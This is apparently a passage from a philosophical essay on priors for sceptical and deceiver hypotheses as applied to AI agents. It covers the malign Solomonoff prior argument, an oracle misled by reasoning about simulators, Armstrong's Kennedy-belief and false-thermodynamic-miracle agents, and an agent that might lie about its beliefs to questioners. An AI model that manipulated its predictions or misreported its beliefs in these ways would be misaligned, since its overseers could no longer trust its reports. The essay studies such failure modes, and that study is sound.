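A description-length prior favours the ordinary world only if sceptical hypotheses take longer to describe. Huemer argues that they fare worse than the ordinary world however one describes them. He begins with a broad brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, on which otherwise unspecified scientists are using a computer to stimulate a brain. They could give the brain any experience, so the hypothesis predicts almost nothing. To show how little, Huemer had a computer generate 200 pictures by giving a random colour to every point in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. They all looked like the same static. Nearly all possible sequences of experience would be just as meaningless.

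A sceptic can reply that scientists would not choose experiences at random. Huemer agrees that their purposes matter, but they could have a great many. They might want to give the brain pleasure, amuse themselves, or produce only the sensation of purple. Very few purposes would lead them to simulate a bland life in the early twenty-first century, and they would also need equipment that never lags and a program with no noticeable bugs.

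The sceptic can then add the missing details to the hypothesis. On a narrow version, the scientists have both the wish and the ability to give the brain coherent experiences like ours. This version does predict coherent experience, but its prior is

P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(coherent experience | broad)

If a demon could produce any experience, then our actual experience is very unlikely given that demon. Defining the demon as one that produces exactly this experience moves the improbability from the likelihood to the prior, so the product of the two is unchanged, as with the oracle's deceiver.

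One might object that the ordinary hypothesis doesn't predict our exact experiences either, since nobody could have deduced the yellow tablecloth on Huemer's table from the hypothesis that his senses are reliable. Huemer replies that any broad hypothesis fails to predict such details, so we should compare how well the two hypotheses explain general features of our experience, such as our seeming to see lasting objects. To predict those from the ordinary hypothesis, we have to add that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. But we have to add the same about the vat and the computer to the vat hypothesis, and it still doesn't follow that the brain will have orderly experiences.

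Huemer uses the same test on scientific theories. In Newton's day, someone could have said that God moves the planets directly and happens to choose the paths that Newton calculated. That theory fits any motion, so the actual motions hardly support it. Copernicus also asked people to reject how things looked, but his theory allowed only certain motions, so people could take it seriously.

By this test, some deceiver hypotheses are serious theories. A forger who wants the oracle to believe that people have read its answer must send the kind of messages that readers would send. We can therefore make a definite prediction from his aim, and the afternoon's messages match it. Huemer's argument is strong against an all-powerful demon with unknown intentions, but it gives us little reason to assign a very low prior to a forger whose intention is obvious.

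It is also weaker against a sceptic who copies the ordinary theory. The economist Bryan Caplan asked Huemer why we couldn't compare the real world with a simulation of it. Huemer replied that one can always add assumptions to the vat hypothesis until it entails the evidence, but that each addition makes the hypothesis less probable. That is correct, but a sceptic can keep the additions short. The description of the ordinary world appears in both hypotheses, so it cancels out. If the simulators live under the same laws they simulate, the sceptic does not have to describe those laws twice. The sceptic still has to describe the simulators and their computer, which might take a few dozen bits or a few thousand.

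Jonathan Vogel considered this sort of sceptic in 1990. In *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, Carter describes Vogel's example, in which you seem to see a hyacinth beside your door. In the ordinary world, a hyacinth is there. In a simulation, a piece of computer disk holds a file about a hyacinth, and some physical property of the file, which Vogel calls a "pseudo location", makes the flower appear beside the door. Every object has a counterpart on the disk and every property has a substitute, so the two explanations have the same structure. Vogel concedes that neither is simpler in that respect.

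He thinks the difference lies in space. Two solid objects cannot be in the same place at once, and we need no extra law to explain this. But nothing about computer files stops two of them from having the same pseudo-location, so the simulation needs an additional rule to keep its objects apart. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, extends the argument to perspective. A disc looks elliptical from most angles and circular from a few, and it looks larger as you approach it. If there is a disc, geometry accounts for all these appearances together, whereas a deceiver has to arrange for them to match.

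These arguments favour the ordinary world, but perhaps not by much. A competent simulator could produce every matching appearance with one geometrical routine. That routine and the rule against overlapping objects would add a limited number of bits. The philosopher Ernest Sosa raises a more basic objection, and Carter agrees with him. Anyone who infers an external world from experience must first describe the experience without assuming that world, and Sosa doubts that such a description would be rich enough to support the inference. The objection seems less troubling for an artificial agent whose observations are already a string of bits, because the designer can state the data without mentioning external objects.

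### The bias against misleading evidence

Perhaps we don't need a theory of simplicity to justify low priors for sceptical hypotheses. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, a paper in the journal *Philosophers' Imprint*, points out that anyone who learns from inconclusive evidence already has a bias against them. Suppose that evidence E supports a hypothesis H without proving it. Then H is more probable than not-H given E, which by the rules of probability is true only if

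P(E and H) > P(E and not-H)

These are prior probabilities, so the inequality must hold before anyone has seen E. The worlds on the right are those where E occurs but H is false, so E is misleading. Anyone who lets E count in favour of H must have considered these worlds less probable from the start. Brains in vats are an extreme case, since nearly all their evidence misleads them. Schwarz admits that this bias may seem puzzling, but he sees no way around it. Without the bias, evidence could make a hypothesis probable only by proving it.

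This shows that we need the bias, but not that it is correct. An agent without it would break no rule of probability, but it could learn nothing beyond what its observations entail. A sceptic could accept this argument and say that all our learning depends on an assumption we still have no reason to believe.

The obvious response is to adopt the bias against sceptical hypotheses as a basic principle, so that we may reject them just because they are sceptical. Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, considers and rejects several versions of this. If the sceptic complains that our preference for the everyday view is arbitrary, stipulating that it isn't does not answer the complaint. A defender can reply that justification has to stop somewhere. Vogel doesn't deny this, but he thinks we should stop at this principle only if no better explanation is available.

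He also shows that such principles give wrong answers. In one of his cases, Duke has taken a pill but can't remember whether it came from the aspirin bottle or the LSD bottle. He then sees a rabbit hop past. If we let him trust his eyes by default, he may conclude that the rabbit is real, that he is therefore not hallucinating, and that he therefore took the aspirin. But his evidence does not favour either bottle.

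Limiting the principle to total deception causes a different problem. Historians disagree about whether Jan van Eyck painted the Ghent Altarpiece alone or with his brother Hubert, and Vogel supposes that the evidence slightly favours Jan alone. Sam, an art historian looking at the altarpiece, has to reject the hypothesis that he is a brain in a vat. If he needs a special principle to do so, the vat hypothesis must explain his experience as well as the single-painter hypothesis does, since otherwise he could reject it on ordinary grounds. But then it also explains his experience better than the two-painter hypothesis does. Sam would have to believe, on the evidence alone, that he is more likely to be a brain in a vat than to be looking at the work of two brothers.

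Schwarz's bias avoids this result because it comes in degrees and is not a tie-breaker. But we can't work out the degrees from his argument. If E makes H 99% probable, the misleading worlds together have 1/99 of the probability of the worlds where E is accurate. Most of that share could belong to demons or to honest mistakes, and we need reasons like Huemer's or Vogel's to divide it between them.

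A general bias against misleading evidence is even less help to an agent that supposes X. The agent has to regard the afternoon's messages as misleading whether they came from a series of leaks or from a forger, so the bias gives it no reason to prefer the leaks.

### Adding up the deceivers

So far we have mostly compared the ordinary world with one sceptical hypothesis at a time. Hasan mentions in a footnote that this isn't enough to justify belief in the ordinary world, which would have to be more probable than all of its rivals combined. He suspects it is, but his paper aims only to show that it is more probable than each traditional rival.

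Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, doubts that simplicity can do more than that. He imagines a world with no realistic simulations, then one in which somebody builds a simulation, then one in which the simulated people build another inside it, and so on forever. This series has a simplest world but no most complex one. The probabilities have to sum to one, so Bradley thinks the only way to avoid arbitrary choices is to let them fall as the layers increase. The world without simulations is then more probable than any other single world. But he concludes that the worlds with simulations are together more probable than the one without, and that scepticism remains a serious alternative.

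Bradley's conclusion depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. Suppose that each world in the series is r times as probable as the one before it. The world without simulations then has a probability of 1 − r, and all the others together have r. If r is 0.9, the world without simulations has a probability of only 10%. If each new layer takes 40 extra bits to describe, r is about 10⁻¹², and the worlds with simulations have a negligible total probability. Bradley suggests that with infinitely many possibilities, the first two might differ only infinitesimally in probability, but the probabilities can sum to one without this.

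He also considers a prior that gives each level of complexity roughly the same probability and divides it among the versions at that level. With one universe, Newton's laws either hold or don't, so each version gets half of that level's probability. With two universes, there are four combinations, so each gets a quarter. Any particular sceptical hypothesis is then less probable than any particular ordinary one because there are more sceptical hypotheses, but their total probability has not fallen.

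The probabilities of variants can add up under a description-length prior too. A thousand deceiver hypotheses with 40 extra bits each have about the same total prior as one with 30 extra bits, because a thousand is about 2¹⁰. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior but doubles the number of possible descriptions, so over some range of lengths the number of variants can grow as fast as their individual priors shrink. An agent that represents only one kind of deceiver might therefore greatly underestimate the probability of deception.

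Description length can also mislead us about deceivers who have a motive. A full description of a particular insurance fraud would take many pages, but insurance fraud is common. A hypothesis that includes ordinary human beings already implies that some of them deceive others, so we should base the prior on how often they do so in situations like this one. If operators test one oracle in ten thousand with forged messages, each oracle should start with a prior of about 10⁻⁴, or 13 bits, for such a test, however long a full description of the test would be. We have no such statistics for Cartesian demons, and nothing in the ordinary world implies that they exist, so we have to rely on simplicity instead.

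Some philosophers assign a much higher probability to sceptical hypotheses in general. In *1% Skepticism*, Eric Schwitzgebel reports that he is about 99% confident that he is awake, not massively deluded, and has existed for decades roughly as he thinks. He gives about 1% to all the radically sceptical possibilities combined, and hopes to persuade readers who neglect them to do the same. Some of these possibilities, such as dreaming, involve no deceiver. But a probability of 1% corresponds to a penalty of less than seven bits, so if deceivers account for even a small part of that 1%, they are far more probable than a 40-bit penalty would suggest.

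### The malign-prior argument

One argument goes further, concluding that a prior based on simplicity may favour deceivers over the ordinary world. According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post. He had already warned about sceptical hypotheses in Armstrong's designs. Mark Xu later wrote a fuller account, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

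A program that predicts an agent's observations by simulating our universe must contain the laws of physics and specify where in the universe to find those observations, for instance in the output of one particular camera. But some other universe might have shorter laws and still produce intelligent life. Its inhabitants could work out that somebody elsewhere is making important predictions with the Solomonoff prior. They could then simulate our universe and write the camera's output in a conspicuous place in their own. A program that simulates their universe and reads off what they wrote would predict the agent's observations correctly. If that program is shorter than the one that simulates our universe, the Solomonoff prior gives it more weight.

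To use invented numbers, suppose our laws take 1,000 bits to specify and locating the camera takes another 400. If the other universe's laws take 600 bits, finding the conspicuous place takes 200, and picking out our camera from everything the inhabitants might copy takes 350, their program is 1,150 bits long. That is 250 bits shorter than ours, which makes it 2²⁵⁰ times as probable. The inhabitants save some of these bits by copying only data that will affect important decisions. If one data stream in a quadrillion meets that standard, this saves them about 50 bits.

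The inhabitants can reproduce our observations accurately until the predictor has to answer a question that matters to them, and then output whatever leads the predictor's users to act as the inhabitants wish. No earlier observation would have exposed them, since until then they predicted everything as well as the ordinary program did. This is why Xu calls the prior malign.

David Matolcsi thinks the argument doesn't need the Solomonoff prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines a future human civilisation with an honest, superintelligent oracle. The humans must either go to war with some aliens or give in to their demands for territory. They ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, they would win the war and the president would be pleased.

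But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment would take little compute, and that there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that one likely motive for running it is to influence real oracles that reason this way. The simulators would show the president approving of whichever choice they favour, and the oracle calculates that most of them would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore predicts that he will approve of giving in. If the oracle is in fact real, the humans lose their territory because it reasoned about simulators who never did anything to them.

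Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in how the humans used the oracle. The first is that they and the oracle had different evidence. A farmer on the border can argue that nobody would simulate his whole life just to influence an oracle. The oracle admits that the argument would be good if the farmer existed, but it suspects that the only part of him anyone simulated is the one sentence it has heard.

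The second mistake, which Matolcsi considers more important, was to ask for probabilities instead of expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, and that a real decision affects a trillion times as much as a simulated one. The oracle is then 99.9999% likely to be in a simulation, but a million times more is at stake in the real case than in all the simulations combined. Matolcsi himself thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation that will end with a thank-you message in the sky, but he would turn down a $100 bet on it, because money would be worthless to him if he won.

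Weighing outcomes by their importance would protect people who make decisions this way, but not a system whose designer rewards it only for accuracy, such as the counterfactual oracle. The oracle receives the same reward for a correct forecast in a trivial simulation as for one on which the future of the real world depends.

Matolcsi uses the Solomonoff prior because an infinite universe contains infinitely many real and simulated oracles, and one cannot say which are more numerous without weighting them. The prior gives more weight to an oracle the more briefly one can describe its universe and its place there. Simulators then need to run only one copy in an easily described place, rather than millions.

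A critic can question whether such simulators exist. Let q be the probability that the world contains them. If they run n simulations for each real oracle, and an oracle considers itself equally likely to be any of these, the probability that it is in a simulation is

q · n / (n + 1)

This can never exceed q. If simulators have a penalty of 40 bits, the oracle will not take them seriously however many simulations they run, unless it also believes that a world is more probable because it contains more copies of the oracle. In response to Nick Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated, Bradley similarly argues that simplicity lowers the probability that we live in a world with many simulations, even if most observers in such a world are simulated. This reply does not apply to Matolcsi's oracle, because it reasons about a multiverse so large that somebody in it is almost certainly running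 simulations.

Schwarz's paper suggests a reply to the equal division itself. He imagines that you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. You and the duplicate now have the same experiences and apparent memories. Many philosophers would say you should become unsure which of the two you are, but Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the builder, because on Monday you were sure of it, you knew everything that was going to happen, and nothing you have learned since was a surprise.

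He supports this with a pair of bets. On Monday, you pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. After the duplicate is complete, you are no longer sure that you ever went to school, so you pay $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if you did not. You have paid $1.30 for two tickets that are certain to return exactly $1 in total. An oracle that began with good reason to think it was real could use the same argument to stay confident when somebody starts simulating it. But Matolcsi's oracle infers that simulations are common from what it already knew, without receiving any news about them, so perhaps it should never have been confident that it was real.

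Other critics doubt that the Solomonoff version works at all. Nostalgebraist writes that it never made sense. Simulators with different aims might push a prediction in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that the result would favour any of them. A reader commenting on a post by Cole Wyeth predicts that the argument will break down if anyone tries to formalise it fully. The reader adds that any machine we could build would only approximate the Solomonoff prior, and that the argument may not apply to an approximation.

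Wyeth was a critic of the argument, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he now takes it more seriously. The Solomonoff prior treats the predictor as if it were outside the universe and not running on any computer. A real predictor is part of the world it predicts, so somebody might be able to exploit this false assumption. Wyeth still has many reservations, and Matolcsi admits that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the intermediate term.

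Even a weak argument of this kind can be important to an agent that can no longer use the ordinary explanation. Someone who thinks the malign-prior argument has a one in a thousand chance of being sound has given simulators a prior of roughly one in a thousand. If one in a million of those simulators would erase the oracle's answer and then fake an afternoon of messages, the product is 10⁻⁹. That is a thousand times larger than the product for the forger, which was itself ten thousand times larger than the product for the leaks.

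## Following an agent's explanations as contrary evidence accumulates

The oracle had to explain messages from a single afternoon. If contrary evidence keeps arriving for years, an agent may have to change its explanation several times, because a hypothesis that explains the first week's evidence can predict the second week's badly. Armstrong's agent, which has a zero prior for President Kennedy's assassination, changes its explanation several times, and he argues that it ends up with nearly the same expectations as everyone else.

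### From faked films to a single miracle

Armstrong first imagines the agent in charge of Kennedy's security in Dallas. The agent is certain that nobody can assassinate him, so it sends the Secret Service home. The false belief probably does the most harm here, before there is any evidence against it.

After the shooting, the agent explains away each piece of evidence separately. It rejects the films and decides that the witnesses are deluded and that the body belongs to a twin or an actor. Separate excuses quickly become improbable in combination. If three excuses are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, their joint probability is one in a billion. A single conspiracy that would have produced all the same evidence is a thousand times more probable, even with a prior of one in a million. The agent therefore comes to believe in a vast conspiracy to hide the fact that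 Kennedy survived. The conspiracy has to include the people who spread rival theories about who killed him, because they all agree that he was killed.

The agent then tries to expose the conspiracy and fails. Nobody confesses, and the agent finds no document that contradicts the official account. Each failure makes it less likely that the conspirators make mistakes, so the agent comes to believe that they never do. It also stops expecting the next piece of evidence to expose them, because people who have faked everything so well so far will probably fake the next piece well too.

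Armstrong thinks that if the investigation is thorough enough, even the flawless conspiracy becomes less probable than a miracle, such as Oswald firing and missing at the same moment that Kennedy's head exploded from unrelated natural causes. An agent that accepts one miracle has reason to look for more. When it finds none, it concludes that the miracle will never happen again and that no physical test could detect it. The agent still gives the assassination a probability of zero, but its expectations about the future are now almost indistinguishable from those of a normal agent. Armstrong calls the miracle a scrambling point, a random event after which different pasts lead to the same future, or the same past leads to different futures. Designers can also build such points on purpose.

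The agent has gone through both sides of a dilemma that Mandik (2007), in *Shit Happens*, takes from the philosopher Brian Keeley. People who believe in large conspiracies have to distrust more and more institutions, while people who reject them have to accept that some historical events had causes but happened for no reason. Mandik prefers the second option. A conspiracy theory attributes many beliefs and desires to its conspirators, and one can usually swap some of these for others and still fit the evidence. He concludes that nobody has more reason to believe a given conspiracy theory than its alternatives.

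This is a good argument against settling on any particular plot, but a weaker one against the claim that there was some plot, because the probabilities of all the variants add up. The Kennedy agent can be sure of a conspiracy for a long time without knowing who the conspirators are or what they want.

### Testing the sequence with numbers

Armstrong gives no figures, but it is easy to try some. Suppose that a leaky conspiracy has a prior of 10⁻⁶, and that each inquiry has a 10% chance of exposing it. A miracle has a prior of 10⁻²⁰ and leaves nothing to find. Both explain the original evidence equally well. Every fruitless inquiry multiplies the leaky conspiracy's product of prior and likelihood by 0.9 and leaves the miracle's unchanged, so after n inquiries the miracle is more probable if

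10⁻⁶ × 0.9ⁿ < 10⁻²⁰

The odds against the miracle started at a hundred trillion to one, and about 306 failed inquiries were enough to reverse them.

The numbers so far are consistent with Armstrong's claim, but the list leaves out a conspiracy with no chance of exposure. Suppose such a conspiracy has a prior of 10⁻¹⁵.

| Fruitless inquiries | Leaky conspiracy | Perfect conspiracy | Miracle | Agent's probability that the next inquiry exposes a conspiracy |
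|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10% |
| 197 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 4.9% |
| 250 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.04% |
| 306 | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001% |

The perfect conspiracy becomes the most probable explanation after about 197 inquiries and remains so. The miracle still becomes more probable than the leaky conspiracy after 306 inquiries, but by then the perfect conspiracy is 100,000 times more probable than either. It remains 100,000 times more probable than the miracle because no inquiry can distinguish between the two.

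The miracle becomes more probable than the perfect conspiracy, as it does in Armstrong's version, only if the conspiracy has a lower prior or some small chance of being exposed. If each inquiry had one chance in a thousand of exposing the conspiracy, the miracle would become more probable after about 11,500 inquiries without exposing it. The last step, from miracles in general to a single miracle, works the same way. If the hypothesis that miracles sometimes happen is initially a hundred times more probable than the single miracle, but predicts another miracle in 1% of the cases the agent examines, it becomes less probable than the single miracle after about 458 ordinary cases.

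Other hypotheses could end the sequence earlier. A Cartesian demon with a prior of 10⁻¹², roughly the penalty for 40 extra bits, would replace the leaky conspiracy as the most probable explanation after about 131 inquiries and remain so permanently. The order of explanations therefore depends on the priors, which the thought experiment does not specify, and it is unclear how anyone could establish the prior of a miracle.

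The agent may also be unsure how leaky the conspiracy is. Suppose it initially considers every leak rate between 0 and 100% equally likely. The chance of n fruitless inquiries is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks so slowly that it would take about 10¹⁴ of them for the miracle to become as probable as the conspiracy. The agent's forecasts improve much sooner, because it keeps believing in the conspiracy but gradually lowers its estimate of the leak rate. After n failures, it gives the next inquiry a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which is down to 1% after 98 failures.

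### How leaky are conspiracies?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives some basis for choosing a leak rate. Grimes assumes that every conspirator has the same small chance of giving the secret away each year, and estimates this chance from three conspiracies that insiders exposed. His lowest estimate, about four in a million, comes from the US National Security Agency surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. His highest, about 60 times larger, comes from the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. By his formula, a conspiracy with a 10% risk of exposure per year would have about 27,000 members at the lowest rate and about 450 at the highest.

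These estimates are rough. Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as conspirators, which makes each of them look better at keeping secrets than they probably were. His sample includes only exposed conspiracies, which biases the estimates the other way. He acknowledges this bias but thinks his generous headcounts outweigh it. He also leaves out investigation by outsiders, which is what the Kennedy agent does.

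Still, his model suggests that the agent should respond to repeated failure by supposing a smaller conspiracy. At the lowest rate, 125 people could keep a secret for a century with only a 5% risk of exposure. The agent can therefore keep shrinking the conspiracy, long before it needs a miracle, until the group is too small to have faked so much evidence. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) quotes Machiavelli's remark that when many men keep a conspiracy secret for a long time, "it is held to be a miraculous thing". For the Kennedy agent, conspiracy and miracle are indeed similarly probable by the time the group has become that small.

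### When the agent's predictions become normal

Armstrong's conclusion about predictions is more secure than his order of explanations. The perfect conspiracy, the miracle and the ordinary account all imply that further inquiries will find nothing, so the agent will make the same forecasts whichever it settles on.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a limit on an agent's total prediction error. If one of the agent's hypotheses has prior w and predicts every observation correctly and with certainty, then the probabilities the agent gives to outcomes that don't occur add up to at most ln(1/w) over all steps.

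If the agent considers only the leaky conspiracy and the miracle, the miracle has a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁴ and the limit is about 32.2. The actual total is about 30.6, nearly all from some 300 forecasts that each gave exposure a 10% chance. If the agent also considers the perfect conspiracy, the limit falls to 20.7 and the total to 19.7. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the prior, an extremely improbable hypothesis can correct an agent's forecasts within a few hundred observations.

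Hutter assumes that the agent considers the true hypothesis, but the Kennedy agent has ruled out the assassination. However, a hypothesis in Hutter's framework is only a rule for predicting observations, so a hypothesis involving a miracle can replace the true one if it predicts the same observations.

An agent with no such substitute may never converge. If it considers only conspiracies with a fixed chance of slipping at every inquiry, it gives an endless run of fruitless inquiries zero probability, while a normal agent is sure that the run will continue. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that one agent's predictions will merge with another's as both see more of the same data, if every event with zero probability for the first also has zero probability for the second. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, restate the theorem and show that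 this condition, which the agent here fails to meet, is also essentially necessary.

The outcome depends on which conspiracies are on the list. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents whose hypotheses may all be false, and their beliefs settle on whichever hypotheses fit the data best. If the list contains only leak rates of 10% and 1%, the agent settles on 1% and from then on expects every inquiry to have a 1% chance of exposing the conspiracy.

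The agent that considers every leak rate possible is an intermediate case. As inquiries fail, the probability it gives to exposure at the next one shrinks towards zero, so its short-term forecasts look normal. But it still gives an endless run of failures a probability of zero, so it remains certain that somebody will expose the conspiracy one day.

For Esponda and Pouzo, the best fit also depends on the agent's actions, since these affect the data it receives. Suppose that exposing the conspiracy is worth 100 to the agent and an inquiry costs 15. Even at the start, a 10% chance of success gives an inquiry an expected benefit of only 10, so the agent never makes one. It continues to believe in a leaky conspiracy and to expect that anyone else's inquiry would have a 10% chance of success. Yet it behaves just like a normal agent, who also makes no inquiries. Most people could probably disbelieve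 in the assassination in this way without anyone noticing.

### Normal predictions and abnormal choices

An agent can also predict normally but act strangely. Hutter shows that decisions become nearly optimal as predictions improve, but in his setting the loss from each decision is at most 1 and depends only on the agent's choice and what it observes next. The Kennedy agent may care about facts it will never observe.

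If the agent believes in the miracle, it will leave Oswald off a list of murderers because it thinks he missed. If it believes in the perfect conspiracy, it may think that Kennedy went into hiding, and it might set aside a pension for him even though it never expects him to collect it. In both cases it predicts tomorrow's newspapers as well as anyone does.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyses a milder false belief with a similar effect. A team member is certain that his ability is higher than it really is, and he judges his teammates by the team's results. In one version of the model, output is his ability plus theirs, minus a loss if his management style doesn't suit their true ability.

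In an example with invented numbers, his ability and his teammates' ability are both 10, but he is certain that his own is 12. He expects an output of 22 and gets 20. He therefore thinks less of his teammates and starts to control them more closely, which lowers output further, and he blames them for that too. If misjudging them by 4 lowers output by 2, he eventually settles on 6 as his estimate of their ability. He then expects 12 + 6 = 18, and the team produces 10 + 10 − 2 = 18.

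His forecasts are now right on average, so the results give him no reason to doubt himself, but the team is permanently worse off. Heidhues and colleagues find that if his behaviour was roughly right at first, being unable to change it would have left him closer to the truth. They also find that the false belief does no lasting harm if output depends on the two abilities only through some combined quantity, such as their total, because his errors then cancel out. He thinks the abilities are 12 and 8 when they are 10 and 10, but the total is 20 either way, so he chooses the right amount of effort. For the Kennedy agent, the miracle cancels the false belief about the assassination in the same way, but only for choices that depend only on what it will observe.

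A deceiver can also make the predictions themselves go wrong later. Some conspirators might intend to keep the secret forever, and others to reveal everything on the hundredth anniversary in 2063. Until that date, both groups would produce the same evidence. If the agent considers the second plan a tenth as probable as the first, it will assign a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, to a revelation in 2063, and no inquiry before then can change this. Hutter's limit allows such an error because it restricts the total error, not when errors occur. An error of 9% is small compared with a total of 19.7, but the agent may have risked a great deal on that one date.

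Because motives are interchangeable, as Mandik observes, evidence can fit many combinations of the conspirators' beliefs and desires without determining what they will do next. An agent that has settled on a purposeless miracle as its explanation has no one's plans to consider, so it does not need to prepare for a change of conduct.

### How an observer could tell which stage the agent has reached

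The agent's investigations, bets and expectations give different signs at each stage.

| Favoured explanation | What it investigates | What it bets on | What it expects next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fakes | Each film, witness and document | A given item is fake | Genuine evidence that Kennedy survived |
| Leaky conspiracy | Links between witnesses and officials, and possible defectors | Somebody will confess | A leak |
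| Perfect conspiracy | Little about Kennedy, but the same institutions' work on other subjects | Nobody will confess | More convincing evidence of an assassination |
| Miracles in general | Other events without an adequate cause | Further miracles, at long odds | A miracle somewhere else |
| One unrepeatable miracle | Nothing unusual | The same outcomes as a normal agent | The same events as a normal agent |

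Bets are the most precise of these signs, because the most an agent would pay for a bet shows the probability it assigns. If the agent cares only about money, the numbers in the earlier table imply that it would at first pay up to ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next inquiry exposes a conspiracy. After 197 failures it would pay up to about five cents, and after 250, less than a twentieth of a cent.

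The agent's spending on investigations is a rougher guide to its beliefs. If exposure is worth 100 and an inquiry costs 1, the agent stops once the chance of success drops below 1%, after about 218 inquiries. An observer who sees it stop can't tell whether it believes in a perfect conspiracy, believes in a miracle, or has run out of inquiries it considers worth the cost. Offering it a bet on an inquiry that someone else pays for would distinguish the last case from the other two.

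It is harder to tell whether the agent believes in the perfect conspiracy or the miracle, because no bet on the results of future inquiries can distinguish them. The observer needs to give the agent a choice that depends on the hidden fact itself or on the honesty of the supposed conspirators. For example, the observer could ask the agent, in an unrelated criminal case, to rely on a laboratory that examined the Kennedy evidence. An agent that believes the laboratory faked its results would want a second opinion, while one that believes in the miracle would have no special reason to want one.

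Asking the agent what it believes would be simpler, but an agent that believes in a conspiracy might suspect the person asking and give a false answer.

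## Predicting the choices of an agent that values only the unlikely case

The Kennedy agent behaves strangely because it holds a false belief. An agent with altered goals can behave just as strangely without believing anything false. To predict what it will do, we take the formula for expected utility and replace the utility of every world where X fails with a constant c:

EU(α) = P(X) · u(α if X) + P(not-X) · c

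Suppose the agent is choosing between α and another action ω, and neither affects the probability of X. The constant terms are then equal, and subtracting one expected utility from the other leaves

EU(α) − EU(ω) = P(X) · [u(α if X) − u(ω if X)]

As long as P(X) is above zero, α has higher expected utility than ω exactly when it does better in the X worlds. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as maximising expected utility given X, however small P(X) is. If α is worth 10 in the X worlds, ω is worth 9, and X has a probability of one in a million, then α's expected utility is higher by only a millionth of a unit. The agent still picks α, because it values nothing outside the X worlds.

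Once the agent has seen evidence E, P(X | E) replaces P(X), and the utilities in the brackets become averages over the X worlds that fit E. The weights are the shares within X that we calculated for the oracle's afternoon of messages. To predict the agent's next choice, we need those shares and the result of each action in each X world, but not how strongly the agent believes that X failed.

For the same reason, an observer can't tell from the agent's choices whether its designer changed its beliefs or its goals. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives the example of an investor who buys bonds instead of stocks, either because he dislikes losses more than other people do or because he thinks losses are more likely than they do. Professional traders often model losses as more likely than they are, simply because it makes the mathematics easier.

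Asking the agent may not help either. If it chooses its answers the way it chooses its other actions, it will give the answer that does best in the worlds where X happened, and in those worlds "X happened" is true. The operators will hear its accurate beliefs only if something other than its goals determines its reports, such as a separate routine that reads out its probabilities.

### False thermodynamic miracles

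Armstrong's main example of such an agent involves a wire that runs through a noisy gas. A signal sent down the wire almost always gets through, but very occasionally the gas molecules might happen to move together in a way that replaces the signal with a random one. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle and uses it as X. He assumes that the agent can't cause a miracle or make one more likely, and he gives the agent the same utility in every world without one.

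At the far end of the wire is another AI, currently dormant, that turns on if it receives a particular 100-digit binary code, ON, and erases itself if it receives any other code. The designers send ON. The agent expects this and is almost certain that the code will arrive unchanged. In the X worlds, however, 100 random bits come out of the gas, and they match ON with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The agent therefore plans as if the dormant AI were about to erase itself. This could be useful to a designer who wants the agent to work without relying on the other AI.

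Then ON arrives, as the agent expected. This excludes every world where the noise produced a different code. In Armstrong's account, the only X world left is one where the miracle happened and replaced ON with an identical ON. The agent now acts as if that had happened, although the designers know that the original signal went through. Armstrong named the idea after this false miracle. Since the other AI is awake in that world too, the agent abandons its earlier plans and takes the other AI into account, much as an agent with ordinary goals would.

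The agent knows from the beginning that it will almost certainly have to reverse its plans, but it doesn't prepare for this. To see why, let ε be the probability of a miracle.

| What happens | Probability | Does the agent reverse its plans? | Do its actions affect its utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miracle, and ON arrives | 1 − ε | Yes | No |
| Miracle, and ON arrives anyway | ε · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Yes | Yes |
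| Miracle, and another code arrives | ε · (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | No | Yes |

In nearly all the worlds where the agent reverses its plans, nothing it does affects its utility. Suppose that preparing to work alone is worth 10 if the other AI erases itself and 0 if it wakes up, and that preparing to work together is worth 10 if it wakes up and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the constant, preparing to work alone has an expected utility of almost 10ε, about 10³⁰ times that of preparing to work together. The agent would not give up even a billionth of a unit of utility to keep the option of working together open.

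The agent is consistent. It follows a single plan, to prepare to work alone and change course if ON arrives, and no other plan does better in the X worlds. But the people around it experience the results in the actual world. An early critic of a closely related design pointed out that such an agent would accept terrible bets. It could offer a businessperson everything it owns if the almost certain outcome occurs, in return for ten times as much if it doesn't. The businessperson would gladly accept. The agent would expect to lose, but only in worlds where its losses don't affect its utility.

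### A deceiver on the wire

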